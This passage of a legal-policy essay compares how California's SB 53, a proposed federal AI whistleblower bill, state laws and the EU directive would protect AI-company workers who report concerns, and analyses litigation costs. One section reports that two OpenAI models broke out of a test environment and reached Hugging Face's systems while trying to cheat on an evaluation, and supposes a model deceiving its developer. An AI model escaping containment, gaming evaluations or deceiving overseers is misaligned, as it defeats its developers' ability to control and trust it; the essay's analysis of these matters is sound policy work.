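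The trial judge answered that Monohon had reported a hazard and had not refused to follow the rule. The jury awarded him $500,000. The judge later overturned the verdict because he found the concern unreasonable, but the Eighth Circuit restored it. The appeals judges admitted that a mistaken report can waste managers' time, but said Congress had decided the benefits outweighed that. They also stressed that reporting a hazard does not give workers the right to stop work, so the worker in BNSF's example may complain about his hard hat but still has to wear it.

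Employers still have other defences under the railway clause. A company can dismiss a report as nonsense without investigating it, as long as it does not punish the person who made it. If the belief a worker claims to have held is absurd, that is evidence that she did not really hold it. A worker also cannot invent a more serious concern afterwards. On appeal, Ziparo's lawyers compared the false computer entries to an air traffic controller lying about the position of aircraft, but the Second Circuit refused to consider that theory because Ziparo had said nothing like it at the time.

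One safeguard the court relied on in 2021 was that a worker would need some proof of a retaliatory motive, and that a dismissal soon after a report would not be enough. When the case returned, the Second Circuit dropped both requirements in *Ziparo v. CSX Transportation* (2025) because of the Supreme Court's ruling in Trevor Murray's case. Close timing alone can now show that a report contributed to a dismissal. Employers can still argue that they would have fired the worker anyway, but CSX could not win on that ground without a trial because it had fired only six of the 17 employees it had charged with similar mistakes. The objection is therefore stronger than it was in 2021, though a company that treats comparable mistakes alike has less to fear.

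British law deals with an employee who keeps repeating a concern better than a law that requires only sincerity does, because it requires the employee's belief to be reasonable. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, describes a worker who suspected that an insurance claim was fraudulent. His manager obtained a second expert opinion, which agreed with the first, and told him to move on, but he kept repeating the allegation. The tribunal held that his earlier disclosures remained protected but the later ones were not, because his belief was no longer reasonable. In an AI company, though, the team that answers the concern may be the one that wants to release the model, so a court should ask whether the team addressed the evidence or simply overruled the employee.

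Defining "safety" may be the hardest drafting problem. The Second Circuit saw no need to define a "hazardous safety or security condition" because juries understand the ordinary words. The railway setting also does much to narrow their meaning. In AI, people use "safety" for everything from a chatbot's rude joke to human extinction. A legislature that didn't want to require a minimum level of harm could still list the subjects it meant to cover, such as threats to life and health, theft of models and loss of control over them. The engineer with the gap in her log would then only have to show that she was reporting a problem of a listed kind.

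## Which real AI concerns each standard covers

Laws that seem very different may lead to the same result for a particular worker. Six concerns can show whether they do: a model that may escape its test environment, a chatbot that worsens users' mental illness, a model that gives effective help with conventional explosives, weak protection of model weights, a false public statement about safety tests, and a biased hiring system.

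The table compares subject matter alone, on the assumption that each worker is protected by the law, reports to someone it allows, and has a reasonable belief. A further assumption is that her employer knows about the problem and has done too little, which satisfies the words "failure to appropriately respond" in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. New York and Illinois share a column because both protect reports of law-breaking and reports of a substantial and specific danger. Courts have ruled on almost none of these combinations, so the answers are interpretations of the text. "Unclear" means that a competent lawyer could argue either side.

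| Concern | Section 1102.5 | SB 53's danger provision | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | New York and Illinois | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model may escape its test | Unclear: did the company break its own framework? | Probably not: "more than 50 people" | Probably: danger to "national security" | Unclear: danger to "public health or safety" | Unclear: the AI Act exempts some testing |
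| Chatbot worsens mental illness | Unclear: depends on chatbot and consumer law | No: "a single incident" of a listed kind | Probably: danger to "public health" | Probably: same words | Unclear: is it banned manipulation? |
| Help with conventional explosives | Unclear: the federal offence requires "knowing" | No: not a listed weapon | Probably: danger to "public safety" | Probably: same idea | Unclear: is it a "systemic risk"? |
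| Weak protection of weights | Yes, if the framework promised better | Probably not: the model itself must do something | Yes: "failure or lapse in security" | Unclear: what would a thief do? | Probably: duty to secure the model |
| False statement about safety tests | Probably: "materially false or misleading" | Only if the hidden danger is catastrophic | Probably: federal law on deception | Probably: a violation of law | Probably: consumer protection |
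| Biased hiring system | Yes: discrimination is a violation | No: no deaths, injuries or property damage | Probably: federal discrimination law | Yes: a violation of law | Unclear: discrimination law is not on the directive's list |

### A model that may escape its test environment

*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out in 2026 and reached Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on an evaluation. If an engineer had warned a federal agency a week earlier that the test environment would not contain the models, she could not have named the flaw they used, because nobody knew of it. But she might have reported that the company was about to test a model's hacking ability behind barriers that nobody had tried against such a skilled model.

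The whistleblower's report fits SB 53's list of routes to harm, which includes a model that evades its developer's control, but the harm is too small. A break-in at a company that hosts AI models falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so she would have to argue that the same model could as easily have reached a hospital or a power grid. A court might agree if the developer's own tests had shown that it could.

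Under section 1102.5 she needs a violation to report, most likely a breach of the company's own framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". She has a violation to report if the framework promised a test network with no outside connection and the actual network had one, but probably not if it promised "appropriate containment". Laws against hacking would not help much, since they generally punish intentional break-ins, and OpenAI did not intend one.

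Suppose instead that the company had hidden the escape and a colleague had complained about the concealment. If nobody was hurt, she could rely only on the model's deception of its developer, and SB 53 excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion might not apply, because a hacking test is arguably not designed to elicit deception. She would still need to show that the deception revealed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

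Sayidali and colleagues use the incident to argue for the federal bill. Under that bill, a court would have to decide whether the engineer could reasonably see a substantial and specific danger. Her case is helped by the fact that the test is imminent. The likelihood of an escape depends on the model's hacking scores and the quality of the barriers. Her case is weaker on the type of harm, because a break-in at one technology company does not obviously endanger public safety. But the bill also covers dangers to national security, and a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself fits that category fairly easily. The New York and Illinois laws do not mention national security.

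In Europe, the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It is unclear whether the exemption still holds when a test reaches another company's computers. If it does, the engineer may have no breach of the act to report.

### Chatbots that harm ill users

Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, imagines an employee who reveals that a chatbot forms emotional attachments with users and contributes to psychotic episodes. He thinks this would probably not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53 but is "certainly" a substantial and specific danger to public health under the federal bill.

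He is right about SB 53, and the employee faces bigger obstacles than the casualty figure. Even if a thousand users died, their deaths would follow a thousand separate conversations, and the law requires a single incident. A chatbot that talks people into delusions through ordinary conversation also doesn't fit any of the law's listed routes to harm, which include helping to make a weapon, attacking computers and evading control.

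Coverage under the federal bill is less certain, though. If an employee reports only that some users get too attached, a judge applying the factors from *Chambers* could find her concern speculative. Her claim would be much stronger if she reported figures from the company's own logs showing that users with signs of psychosis get worse after long sessions, along with evidence that the product team has seen those figures. That report would also give her a strong claim in New York or Illinois.

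Section 1102.5 could help her if she could identify a rule her company has broken. Since January 2026 California has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, so she could report that her company has none. The rule does not clearly cover users whose delusions the chatbot encourages. She might be able to report that harm under consumer law if the company advertises the chatbot as safe for the people it is harming.

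The AI Act bans some AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their age or disability. The ban might cover a chatbot that keeps an ill person talking, but this is easier to argue if the company designed the chatbot to exploit such users than if the company failed to notice them.

### Help with conventional explosives

LawAI's example of a model that gives effective guidance on conventional explosives shows most clearly how odd SB 53's list is. A conventional bomb in a crowded station may kill far more than 50 people and still not count under the list. If the bomber adds radioactive material, the bomb becomes a radiological weapon, and a worker's warning about the model may qualify for protection. A worker who sees the model's test results cannot know which kind of bomb a future user will build.

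It is unclear whether xAI has broken a law. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is suing the company over his dismissal, and his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight cite a federal explosives statute. In *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), they argue that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would be distributing information about prohibited weapons to users who the company "knew or had reason to know" intended violence. The provision they cite is stricter, because it requires the distributor to know that the recipient intends to use the information for a violent federal crime.

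A developer seldom knows what one user among millions is planning. If the user tells the chatbot, a court would have to decide whether the company then "knows", and the answer is uncertain. Kim only has to show that he had reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, but a judge could still find that belief unreasonable if his theory has an obvious gap.

Under the federal bill and the two state laws, the worker would not need to make this argument, because bombs plainly endanger public safety. Her employer would probably reply that instructions for making explosives are already on the internet. SB 53 expressly excludes public information, but these three do not, so the reply would bear only on how much the model increases the likelihood of an attack. Test results comparing people who used the model with people who used a search engine would settle much of that dispute.

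Under European law, the employee would have to connect the danger to a systemic risk. The AI Act's definition requires effects that can spread at scale, and one bombing is a local event. She could argue that the model spreads the ability to make bombs to everyone who uses it. That argument is reasonable but weaker than a similar one about a pathogen.

### Weak protection of model weights

The federal bill's coverage is clearest for an engineer who finds that too many people can copy a frontier model's weights, because the bill's definition of a security vulnerability contains no harm qualifier.

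SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights from internal and external threats. If the developer promised that two people must approve every copy and then let one person approve copies alone, any employee can report the breach under section 1102.5.

The danger provision does not cover the theft of model weights by itself, even though its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's "storage" of a model and the stolen weights of a leading model may be worth more than $1 billion. The loss must arise from an incident in which the model does one of the listed things, and a person copying a file onto a drive does not meet that condition. The engineer would have to argue that the thief could use the model to make, say, a biological weapon that would kill more than 50 people. She has a reasonable case if the model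 can give expert help with that, but not if it is only exceptional at coding.

New York and Illinois set no numerical harm threshold, but she would still need to connect the security lapse to a danger to health or safety. Theft by a foreign government might harm national security without obviously endangering anyone's health. The AI Act is more helpful because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect them adequately against cyberattack, so a serious lapse can breach the act even if nothing has been stolen.

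### False statements about safety tests

Because SB 53 bans false statements, employees can usually report a lie more easily than the danger it hides. The ban also covers what large developers say about following their own frameworks, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If the press office honestly relied on an old test report, the company may have broken no rule, but section 1102.5 still protects an employee who had good reason to believe it had.

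The danger provision protects reports of a lie only if the lie conceals a catastrophic risk. But Section 1107.1 also lets covered employees report violations of SB 53's transparency rules. Ronickher and Rothberg overlook this in their Bloomberg Government article, which describes the law as protecting only reports of catastrophic risk.

If the company lies about its explosives tests, which fall outside SB 53's ban, consumer law may still protect a worker who reports the lie. Kim alleges that he believed xAI was misrepresenting Grok to consumers as safe and unbiased, and his complaint cites California's consumer statutes. A worker who relies on consumer law has to show that the statement would mislead customers, which is easier with an advertisement than with an answer at a conference. Federal law against deceptive business practices could similarly bring the report within the AI Whistleblower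 Protection Act. The EU directive protects whistleblowers who report breaches of European consumer protection law, so the same reasoning probably applies there.

### Biased hiring systems

SB 53's danger provision covers death, serious injury and property damage, so it leaves out biased hiring algorithms, which deprive applicants of jobs. But section 1102.5 still protects a California worker who reports the bias, because discrimination in hiring is already illegal.

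It was somewhat unclear whether discrimination law covered the companies that build these systems, as well as the employers that use them. A worker who believes it does can defend that belief more easily after a ruling of 22 June 2026 in *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that screens job applicants. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss claims under California's employment discrimination law, partly because Workday allegedly designs and operates its screening tools from California. The judge did not find that the tools discriminate, and *Mobley* is not a whistleblower case.

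The result is the same under the other American laws because discriminatory hiring also violates federal and state law. Protection is harder to get in Europe, despite its strict rules on discrimination, because the directive's list of fields includes consumer protection and data protection but not employment discrimination. A worker there would need to report a breach of data protection law, or of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems if they already apply to her employer. Some member states have extended their whistleblower laws beyond the directive's list, so national law might protect her better.

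### What claimants have argued in real disputes

The one recent ruling on a worker who reported a faulty AI tool comes from the federal government, and it centred on a harm qualifier. Santiago (2026) describes the case in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*. In October 2020 the Department of Veterans Affairs took on a technology fellow to help shorten the wait for disability benefit decisions. The department had an AI tool that was supposed to save three to five days on each decision. The fellow analysed 716,000 claims and concluded that the tool added five days on average, and nine weeks in complicated cases.

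The fellow told his supervisor in March 2021, published a blog post in April with the department's approval, and went to the chief technology officer in May after the department repackaged the tool without changing its classifier. The chief technology officer recommended ending the fellow's contract the day before the department withdrew the tool in July. The department removed the fellow on 7 July.

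The fellow relied on the Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects reports of "gross mismanagement" as well as of danger. The Merit Systems Protection Board dismissed his appeal for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding why the department had removed him. On 22 September 2026 the Federal Circuit reversed that decision. It held that his disclosures were detailed and plausibly described a serious error that was "not debatable among reasonable people". In *Chambers*, the same court had refused to apply this demanding standard to reports of danger. The fellow met it with data that few employees could assemble. The ruling lets his case proceed but does not find that the department retaliated.

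The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no category for gross mismanagement. If a private company built a similar tool and fired an employee for reporting that the tool delayed benefits, she would have to identify a federal violation or show that the delays endangered public health, safety or national security.

Kim's case shows how a safety researcher at a frontier company tries to fit his warnings to existing law. He filed it in a California state court on 9 June 2026, and its allegations are not findings. He alleges that from December 2024 he complained that xAI devoted too few resources to safety, warned about AI help with bombs and biological weapons, and later found that Grok discriminated between racial groups. He says he reported this to the legal department in August 2025 and that xAI fired him on 15 September, before a planned presentation to its leaders, as Bloomberg Government's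 *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) also reports. According to Kim, his supervisor told him that the safety project was "not working out".

His main claims are for retaliation under sections 1102.5 and 98.6 of the Labor Code and for dismissal contrary to public policy. None requires a minimum level of harm. He could not use SB 53 because xAI fired him two weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. Its danger provision might have covered his warning about biological weapons, but would not have covered his warnings about bombs and bias.

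On bias, Kim relies partly on a California statute stating that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI. That reads more like a principle than a rule a company can break, so it may help his public policy claim more than his claim under section 1102.5, which requires a violation. His complaint also alleges that his supervisor misrepresented a model to avoid testing that European rules required, which sounds like the plainest law-breaking in the document. However, section 1102.5 covers local, state and federal law, and the complaint does not list European law among the rules behind the section 1102.5 claim.

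Robert Gruendel had an easier task because his concerns involved physical machines. He was head of product safety at Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, and sued in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the company dismissed several of his warnings in its hurry to sell robots, and fired him days after he raised concerns with executives. The company told CNBC that it fired him for "poor performance" and called his allegations "falsehoods", as Kalil reports in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*.

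Gruendel uses the same three main legal bases as Kim. DigiconAsia reports that his claim under section 1102.5 concerns suspected violations of federal safety regulations, including workplace rules. Section 98.6 also helps him because, according to the law firm DDG, the law presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses a worker within 90 days of a protected complaint. The employer can rebut the presumption. None of these claims requires a minimum level of harm. But workplace rules protect workers, and Figure AI also wants to put its robots in homes, so an engineer who worried only about a customer's children would have to rely on a different rule.

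*AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints* (Romero, 2026) reports that a former research director at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, sued in Minnesota on 6 July 2026. She alleges that managers pushed to skip or rush the ethical review of AI research, and that one study team deleted results to hide a 67% error rate. Her whistleblower claim is under the False Claims Act, which deals with fraud against the federal government, so she must connect her complaints to government money. An error rate like that might endanger patients, but the Act doesn't require her to prove that it would. No court had ruled on her claims when Romero wrote.

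The dismissal of a senior OpenAI safety executive in January 2026 has apparently not led to a lawsuit, so there is no legal claim to examine. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. If she sued in California under section 1102.5, she would first have to show that she had reported something she reasonably believed was illegal. Only then would the court consider why OpenAI dismissed her. A law with broader scope could help her meet the first requirement, but the court would still have to decide which explanation of the dismissal was true.

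Nobody in these disputes has relied on SB 53, so they don't test its casualty threshold. They are also a biased sample of AI workers' concerns, because lawyers are more likely to take cases that fit an existing statute, and employees whose warnings don't fit one may never file a claim. The large number of claims about violations of law may therefore reflect what the statutes cover more than what worries people in AI companies.

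### What AI workers know about their protection

Nobody seems to have published a survey, with a stated sample, on whether AI workers know which concerns the law allows them to report. Gantt mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of leading AI companies expressed worry about their employers' approach, but he doesn't give the number of respondents or any percentages, and the employees' worry doesn't show whether they know their rights. The survey that Ganz and Koch cite is about trust in government.

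SB 53 may help some workers by requiring frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either through a workplace notice or in writing at least once a year. Developers do not have to notify employees outside the safety team, although section 1102.5 may still protect those employees.

From January 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish an annual report with anonymised information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This may show what kinds of danger people report, but finding out how many others decided their concern was too small to qualify would require a survey.

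### Where the choice of standard changes the answer

A lower casualty threshold in SB 53 would change few of the answers in the table, though it might help the engineer who foresaw the escape and perhaps the one worried about stolen weights. To cover chatbots and explosives, a legislature would have to remove the list and the single-incident requirement. The threshold would then affect which of those harms the law covers. A popular chatbot could easily meet a threshold of five deaths, while a threshold of 50 might still exclude a model that helps with small bombs.

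Whether a law protects reports of dangers or only reports of violations matters most when a product is new and its effects fall on the public. Discrimination law already covers hiring, and workplace rules cover many of the ways a robot can injure an employee. No comparable set of rules covers a chatbot's psychological effects on users or a model's instructions for making a bomb.

The two broadest positions differ on near misses. A law that protected any honest or reasonable safety report would cover an engineer who thinks a test environment is too weak, even if she had no evidence that a breakout would hurt anyone. It would matter much less to a worker with solid test results on explosives, since most judges would probably find that danger substantial anyway.

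Some concerns, such as a data centre's lawful effect on its neighbours' electricity bills, fall outside nearly all of these standards. A law that covered only safety reports would not protect an employee who reported such concerns, even if it set no minimum level of harm.

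## How a harm qualifier can lengthen or shorten a lawsuit

In October 2025, three months before SB 53 took effect, Sophie Luskin predicted in Tech Policy Press that its "caveats and qualifications will make litigation expensive and prolonged". Her main reason is that companies defend these cases by looking for phrases that limit a statute and arguing for narrow readings. SB 53 limits which developers it covers, which employees it protects and which harms they may report. She asks, for example, whether the 50-person threshold covers a disaster that results from human error or a design flaw. She also expects disputes over what a worker who wins can recover, because the law does not specify back pay, compensation for other losses or punitive damages.

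Luskin also predicts that courts will dismiss many valid cases. This seems to conflict with a forecast of "endless litigation", since dismissed cases are usually short. Both could happen if some workers lose within months and others argue for years over the same definition. A harm qualifier can affect how long a case lasts, how much it costs and how likely a worker is to sue at all, and it may raise some of these while lowering others.

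### How one more element adds work

Suppose a company fires a safety researcher after she warns the Attorney General that its new model gives expert help with a pathogen. Under a law with no minimum level of harm, she would have to show that she reported a safety problem she believed was real and that the report contributed to her dismissal. Under SB 53's danger provision, she would also have to connect her belief to a catastrophic risk.

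A harm qualifier adds work starting with the whistleblower's complaint, which has to allege facts about the weapon, the number of people at risk and the single incident that would harm them. If the complaint lacks detail, the company asks the judge to dismiss the claim. The judge will often let her rewrite the complaint, and the company can then challenge the new version.

Next, she will ask for the test results, the internal risk assessments and the messages about the release date. The company will probably object that these contain trade secrets or information about dangerous biology, and the two sides will negotiate over who may read them. A large developer should have many relevant documents, because AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires it to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the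 state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. If it redacts a published document, it must keep the redacted information for five years.

These records could save her a good deal of money. If the company's own assessment put the model above its threshold for biological weapons, the company will struggle to argue that her worry was unreasonable. If the assessment found little risk and she had read it, she will have to explain why she disagreed. The company must also send monthly updates on its investigation to anyone who reports through the internal channel, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative points out that this leaves a trail of documents for a later lawsuit.

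Then both sides hire experts. A microbiologist can explain what the model's advice would let a novice do, and a specialist in testing models can say whether the company's tests measured that. Because SB 53 excludes information that is already public in a similar form, somebody also has to search the scientific literature. Each expert writes a report and answers the other side's questions under oath.

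The harm element gives the employer another ground for summary judgment. A worker has to prove every element of her claim, so the employer can win by defeating any one of them. If a claim has five disputed elements and she has a 90% chance of proving each, independently of the others, her chance of proving all five is about 59%.

Finally, the losing side can appeal over what the law's words mean. SB 53 does not define "foreseeable", "material", "serious injury" or "single incident". LawAI expects that courts may also have to decide who counts as a covered employee. The first workers to sue will bear the legal costs of getting rulings that later workers can use. Gitau and colleagues make a similar prediction about the words "failure to appropriately respond" in the federal bill.

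Luskin says that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, which send a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court. An arbitrator may well finish sooner than a court would, and there is little scope for appeal. But arbitrators' decisions do not bind courts, so the next worker would have to argue about the same undefined words.

A worker who avoids the harm qualifier can still face arguments about scope. Devin Kim, the former xAI engineer, had to frame his safety warnings as warnings about law-breaking. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes his claim that the company's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". xAI can reply that a forecast of law-breaking is not a report of a violation. The two sides would then have to argue about which laws the chatbot might break and how likely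 that was, which could take as long as arguing about casualties. The extra litigation caused by a harm qualifier should therefore be measured against a lawsuit that has its own disputes about scope, and it is smaller if the worker brings several claims and the company would have to produce most of the same documents anyway.

### What the reasonable-belief test leaves out

Luskin writes that whistleblowers would have to show that the risk is foreseeable and material. SB 53 requires only that they have reasonable cause to believe this, so the court does not have to decide whether an outbreak would have followed.

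This leaves much less to litigate. If the company discovers after firing her that the model's recipe fails in a laboratory, that result is weak evidence of whether her belief was reasonable, so nobody has to repeat the experiment or settle a scientific dispute.

The test still requires experts, though. If California's courts take the worker's training and experience into account, as federal courts do in Sarbanes-Oxley cases, they will compare the researcher with another specialist. It takes technical knowledge to judge whether a competent biosecurity researcher could have read those test results as a threat to more than 50 people.

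The size of a harm can also matter under a law that sets no threshold. In *Beacom v. Oracle America*, an employee complained about a superior's revenue projections and sued under Sarbanes-Oxley after losing his job. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Beacom v. Oracle America, Inc* (2016), the appeals court chose the more lenient of two tests for judging his belief that Oracle was defrauding its investors, but he still lost. The court thought his belief was unreasonable because Oracle had missed the projections by no more than $10 million, a minor discrepancy for a company with billions of dollars in annual revenue.

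The judges could reach that conclusion without a trial, by comparing two sums of money, but their ruling still came more than four years after Oracle fired him in March 2012 (Eighth Circuit, 2016). Even without a harm qualifier in an AI law, employers could still argue that a danger was too small for a sensible person to worry about.

The temporary relief available under SB 53 may also move the argument about harm to an earlier stage of the case. According to FindLaw, a worker who asks for this relief, perhaps to get her job back, has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The judge would then have to make a preliminary assessment of her belief before the two sides have exchanged much evidence. This adds a hearing, but it could shorten the case as a whole. If she gets her job back, her salary lets her afford to wait, and the company has less to gain from delay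 because it has to keep employing her.

### How a threshold can end cases sooner

A judge can apply some of SB 53's limits using the complaint alone. Warnings about conventional bombs, or about suicides after many separate conversations with a chatbot, fall outside the danger provision, so a judge can dismiss a claim under that provision without hearing from any expert. These limits are among those critics dislike most, and they are probably the cheapest to litigate.

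A harm qualifier can also prevent a lawsuit. A lawyer can tell an employee at their first meeting that her warning does not qualify for protection, which can save her the cost of suing. The employer doesn't have to defend a weak case, but it also escapes any inquiry into whether it fired her for telling the truth.

Lawyers who advise employers have predicted the opposite of what Luskin did. After *Beacom*, the law firm Haynes Boone (2016) warned publicly traded companies that the more lenient test would probably bring "more frequent claims that take longer to litigate". This is plausible, because a case that survives summary judgment goes on to a trial or a later settlement. Luskin and Haynes Boone could both be right, because a lenient standard lets more cases continue but gives the parties less to argue about in each one.

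In an invented example, 100 workers sue under a law with no harm threshold, and each case takes two years. The legislature then adds a threshold. Forty of the workers decide not to sue, 30 lose after six months, and the remaining 30 spend three years in court. The average case now takes 21 months instead of 24, even though every case that survives takes a year longer. Seventy of the 100 workers never get a ruling on why they lost their jobs. Someone who looked only at the average might conclude that the threshold had improved the system.

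### Which disputes reach trial

Most lawsuits never reach trial. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, set out an influential theory of which ones do. Both sides can save money by settling, so they go to trial only if they disagree enough about who would win. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, give the condition as:

*p* − *q* > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

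Here *p* is the worker's estimate of her chance of winning, *q* is the employer's estimate of the same chance, *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, *S* is their combined cost of a settlement, and *J* is the award.

A harm qualifier affects both sides of this inequality. It makes a trial more expensive, which gives the parties more reason to settle. But it also gives them another issue to disagree about, which makes settling harder. We can't tell from the theory alone which effect is larger.

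An example from Klerman and Lee suggests that the two sides will disagree most when the facts fall close to the legal line. In it, two litigants each estimate the strength of a case with some error. If the plaintiff thinks the facts fall exactly on the line, she puts her chance of winning at 50%. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation lower, a modest difference, puts her chance at 16%, which is 34 percentage points below her own estimate. If the same difference arises in a case the plaintiff already thinks is weak, the two estimates might be 2.2% and 0.1%, so the two sides barely disagree.

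Under SB 53, then, the casualty threshold should cause little dispute when a danger is clearly far above or below it. The two sides are most likely to fight over a warning of about 50 casualties. A standard such as "substantial" also has close cases, though they involve different dangers, and its boundary is less clear. If neither side can tell where the boundary is, their estimates can differ over a wider range of dangers, and more cases may go to trial until courts have settled what the word means.

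Priest and Klein's theory has limits here because it assumes that both sides have about the same amount at stake and will settle whenever a settlement benefits both. An AI company might pay extra to keep its test results out of a public courtroom, or refuse a cheap settlement to discourage other employees. It also usually knows more than the worker about how dangerous the AI model was. In later litigation models with unequal knowledge, which Klerman and Lee review, defendants who expect to lose tend to settle, so those who go to trial win more often.

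Medical malpractice claims provide some evidence of this. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which experts reviewed the files of both settled and tried claims. Claims in which a doctor had made an error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for claims without an error. If whistleblower cases work the same way, a low success rate at trial would not show that most whistleblowers were wrong.

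Priest and Klein also thought that nearly every case that avoided trial settled. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate closer to two-thirds, because judges end many cases on motions such as summary judgment. A harm qualifier gives employers another argument to make in those motions.

### Why a number can be harder to apply than a word

A legislature that wants to limit protection to serious harm can use a word such as "substantial", which lawyers call a standard, or a number, such as more than 50 people, which they call a rule. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Legislators decide what a rule means before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard means afterwards. A rule is usually harder to write, but it is easier for people to find out what it requires and for courts to apply it.

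A speed limit leads to fewer arguments than a law against driving "unreasonably fast" would, because a driver can check the speedometer against the sign and a police officer can measure the speed. By the same reasoning, SB 53's threshold should make lawsuits shorter than the phrase "substantial and specific danger" does.

A threshold of 50 casualties is harder to apply than a speed limit because speed can be measured, while the casualties a whistleblower fears have not happened and may never happen. Suppose a researcher fears that a model could shut down the computers of ten hospitals without human direction. Each hospital treats 200 emergency patients a day, and she thinks the delays would kill or seriously injure 1% of them. If the hospitals recover in two days, the attack harms 40 people and falls below the threshold. If they take three days, it harms 60 and qualifies. Nobody can know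 how long the repairs would take, so a lawsuit over her dismissal could depend on competing estimates by experts in hospital computing.

Her estimate only has to be reasonable. But if she thinks two days is most likely and three days, with 60 casualties, is quite possible, a court would still have to decide whether that possibility is "material" or whether her best guess has to exceed 50 casualties.

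Under "substantial and specific danger", arguing about repair times would be nearly pointless, because a judge would almost certainly find harm to 40 hospital patients substantial. The vague word "substantial" therefore takes less litigation to apply in this case than the exact number. It takes much more when the harm is smaller or less certain, as with a model that might give a few people mild food poisoning.

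Kaplow also distinguishes when a law gets its content from how complicated that content is. Both rules and standards can be simple or complicated. SB 53 fixes most of its definition in advance, but the definition is complicated. It includes a number, a list of routes to harm and three exclusions, and it keeps vague words such as "foreseeable" and "material". SB 53 could therefore have the drafting costs of a rule and much of the litigation cost of a standard.

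The number of cases matters too. A detailed rule is most worth writing when people will apply it often, as drivers do with speed limits. A vague standard can become clearer as courts rule on it, as has happened with "substantial and specific danger". But if only a handful of AI workers sue each year, and most settle, courts may take a long time to clarify SB 53's vaguer terms.

### What the extra element does to the decision to sue

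The following invented figures show how a harm element can affect a worker who has not yet filed anything. She would receive $600,000 if she won, has a 40% chance of winning, and would spend $150,000 on the case. On average she would receive $240,000 (40% of $600,000), so the lawsuit is worth $90,000 to her after costs.

Now the legislature adds a harm element. She has a 70% chance of proving it, and the documents and experts cost another $75,000. Her chance of winning falls to 28% (70% of 40%) and her costs rise to $225,000. Her expected award is now $168,000, so on average she would lose $57,000 by suing.

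Many employment laws make the employer pay a winning worker's legal costs. This is called fee-shifting, and it changes the result considerably.

| | Without a harm element | With a harm element |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 40% | 28% |
| Cost of the case | $150,000 | $225,000 |
| Expected result if she always pays her own costs | Gain of $90,000 | Loss of $57,000 |
| Expected result if the employer pays her costs when she wins | Gain of $150,000 | Gain of $6,000 |

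Fee-shifting makes the lawsuit barely worthwhile again, with an average gain of $6,000. She still has a 72% chance of losing $225,000, and it would take courage to accept that risk just after losing her salary.

SB 53 has fee-shifting of this kind and gives employers no matching right, but the court does not have to award the fees. Borkenheim, in *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law*, reports a ruling that a worker who sues under section 1102.5 does not count as the winner, and so cannot recover her fees, if the employer proves that it would have fired her anyway. SB 53 gives employers the same defence, so the same limit may apply. If it does, a worker could pay for experts, persuade the court that she reasonably feared a catastrophe, show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and still have to pay her own lawyer.

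Uncertainty about the award can deter a worker from suing as much as the harm element can. If the court reads SB 53's remedies narrowly and the worker in the example can win only $300,000, she can expect to lose $30,000 even without a harm element, unless the employer pays her costs. This supports Luskin's complaint that the remedies are unclear, although the result would probably be fewer lawsuits rather than longer ones.

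### Lawyers who work for a share of the award

Few people who have just lost their jobs can spend $150,000 on a lawsuit. Many rely on a lawyer who charges nothing in advance and takes a share of the award, usually a third, according to Klerman and Lee. The lawyer carries the risk and must decide whether the case is worth taking.

In the example, a third of the award is $200,000. Without a harm element, the lawyer would earn $80,000 on average from a case that costs $150,000 to take to trial. A harm element lowers the average earnings to $56,000 and raises the cost to $225,000. To break even, the lawyer would need an award of about $1.1 million without the harm element and $2.4 million with it. If the lawyer may also keep any fees that the employer has to pay, the break-even awards fall to $675,000 and about $1.7 million.

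Lawyers can still afford to take such cases because they expect most of them to settle before the expensive stages. But a harm element also weakens the worker's position in settlement talks. Suppose the company would spend as much on the trial as she would. A trial would cost the company an average of $390,000, including the award, without the harm element and $393,000 with it, because the company's higher legal costs cancel out its better chance of winning. Settling would therefore save the company about as much as before. But if it knows that neither the worker nor her lawyer can afford a trial, it has little reason to offer her much.

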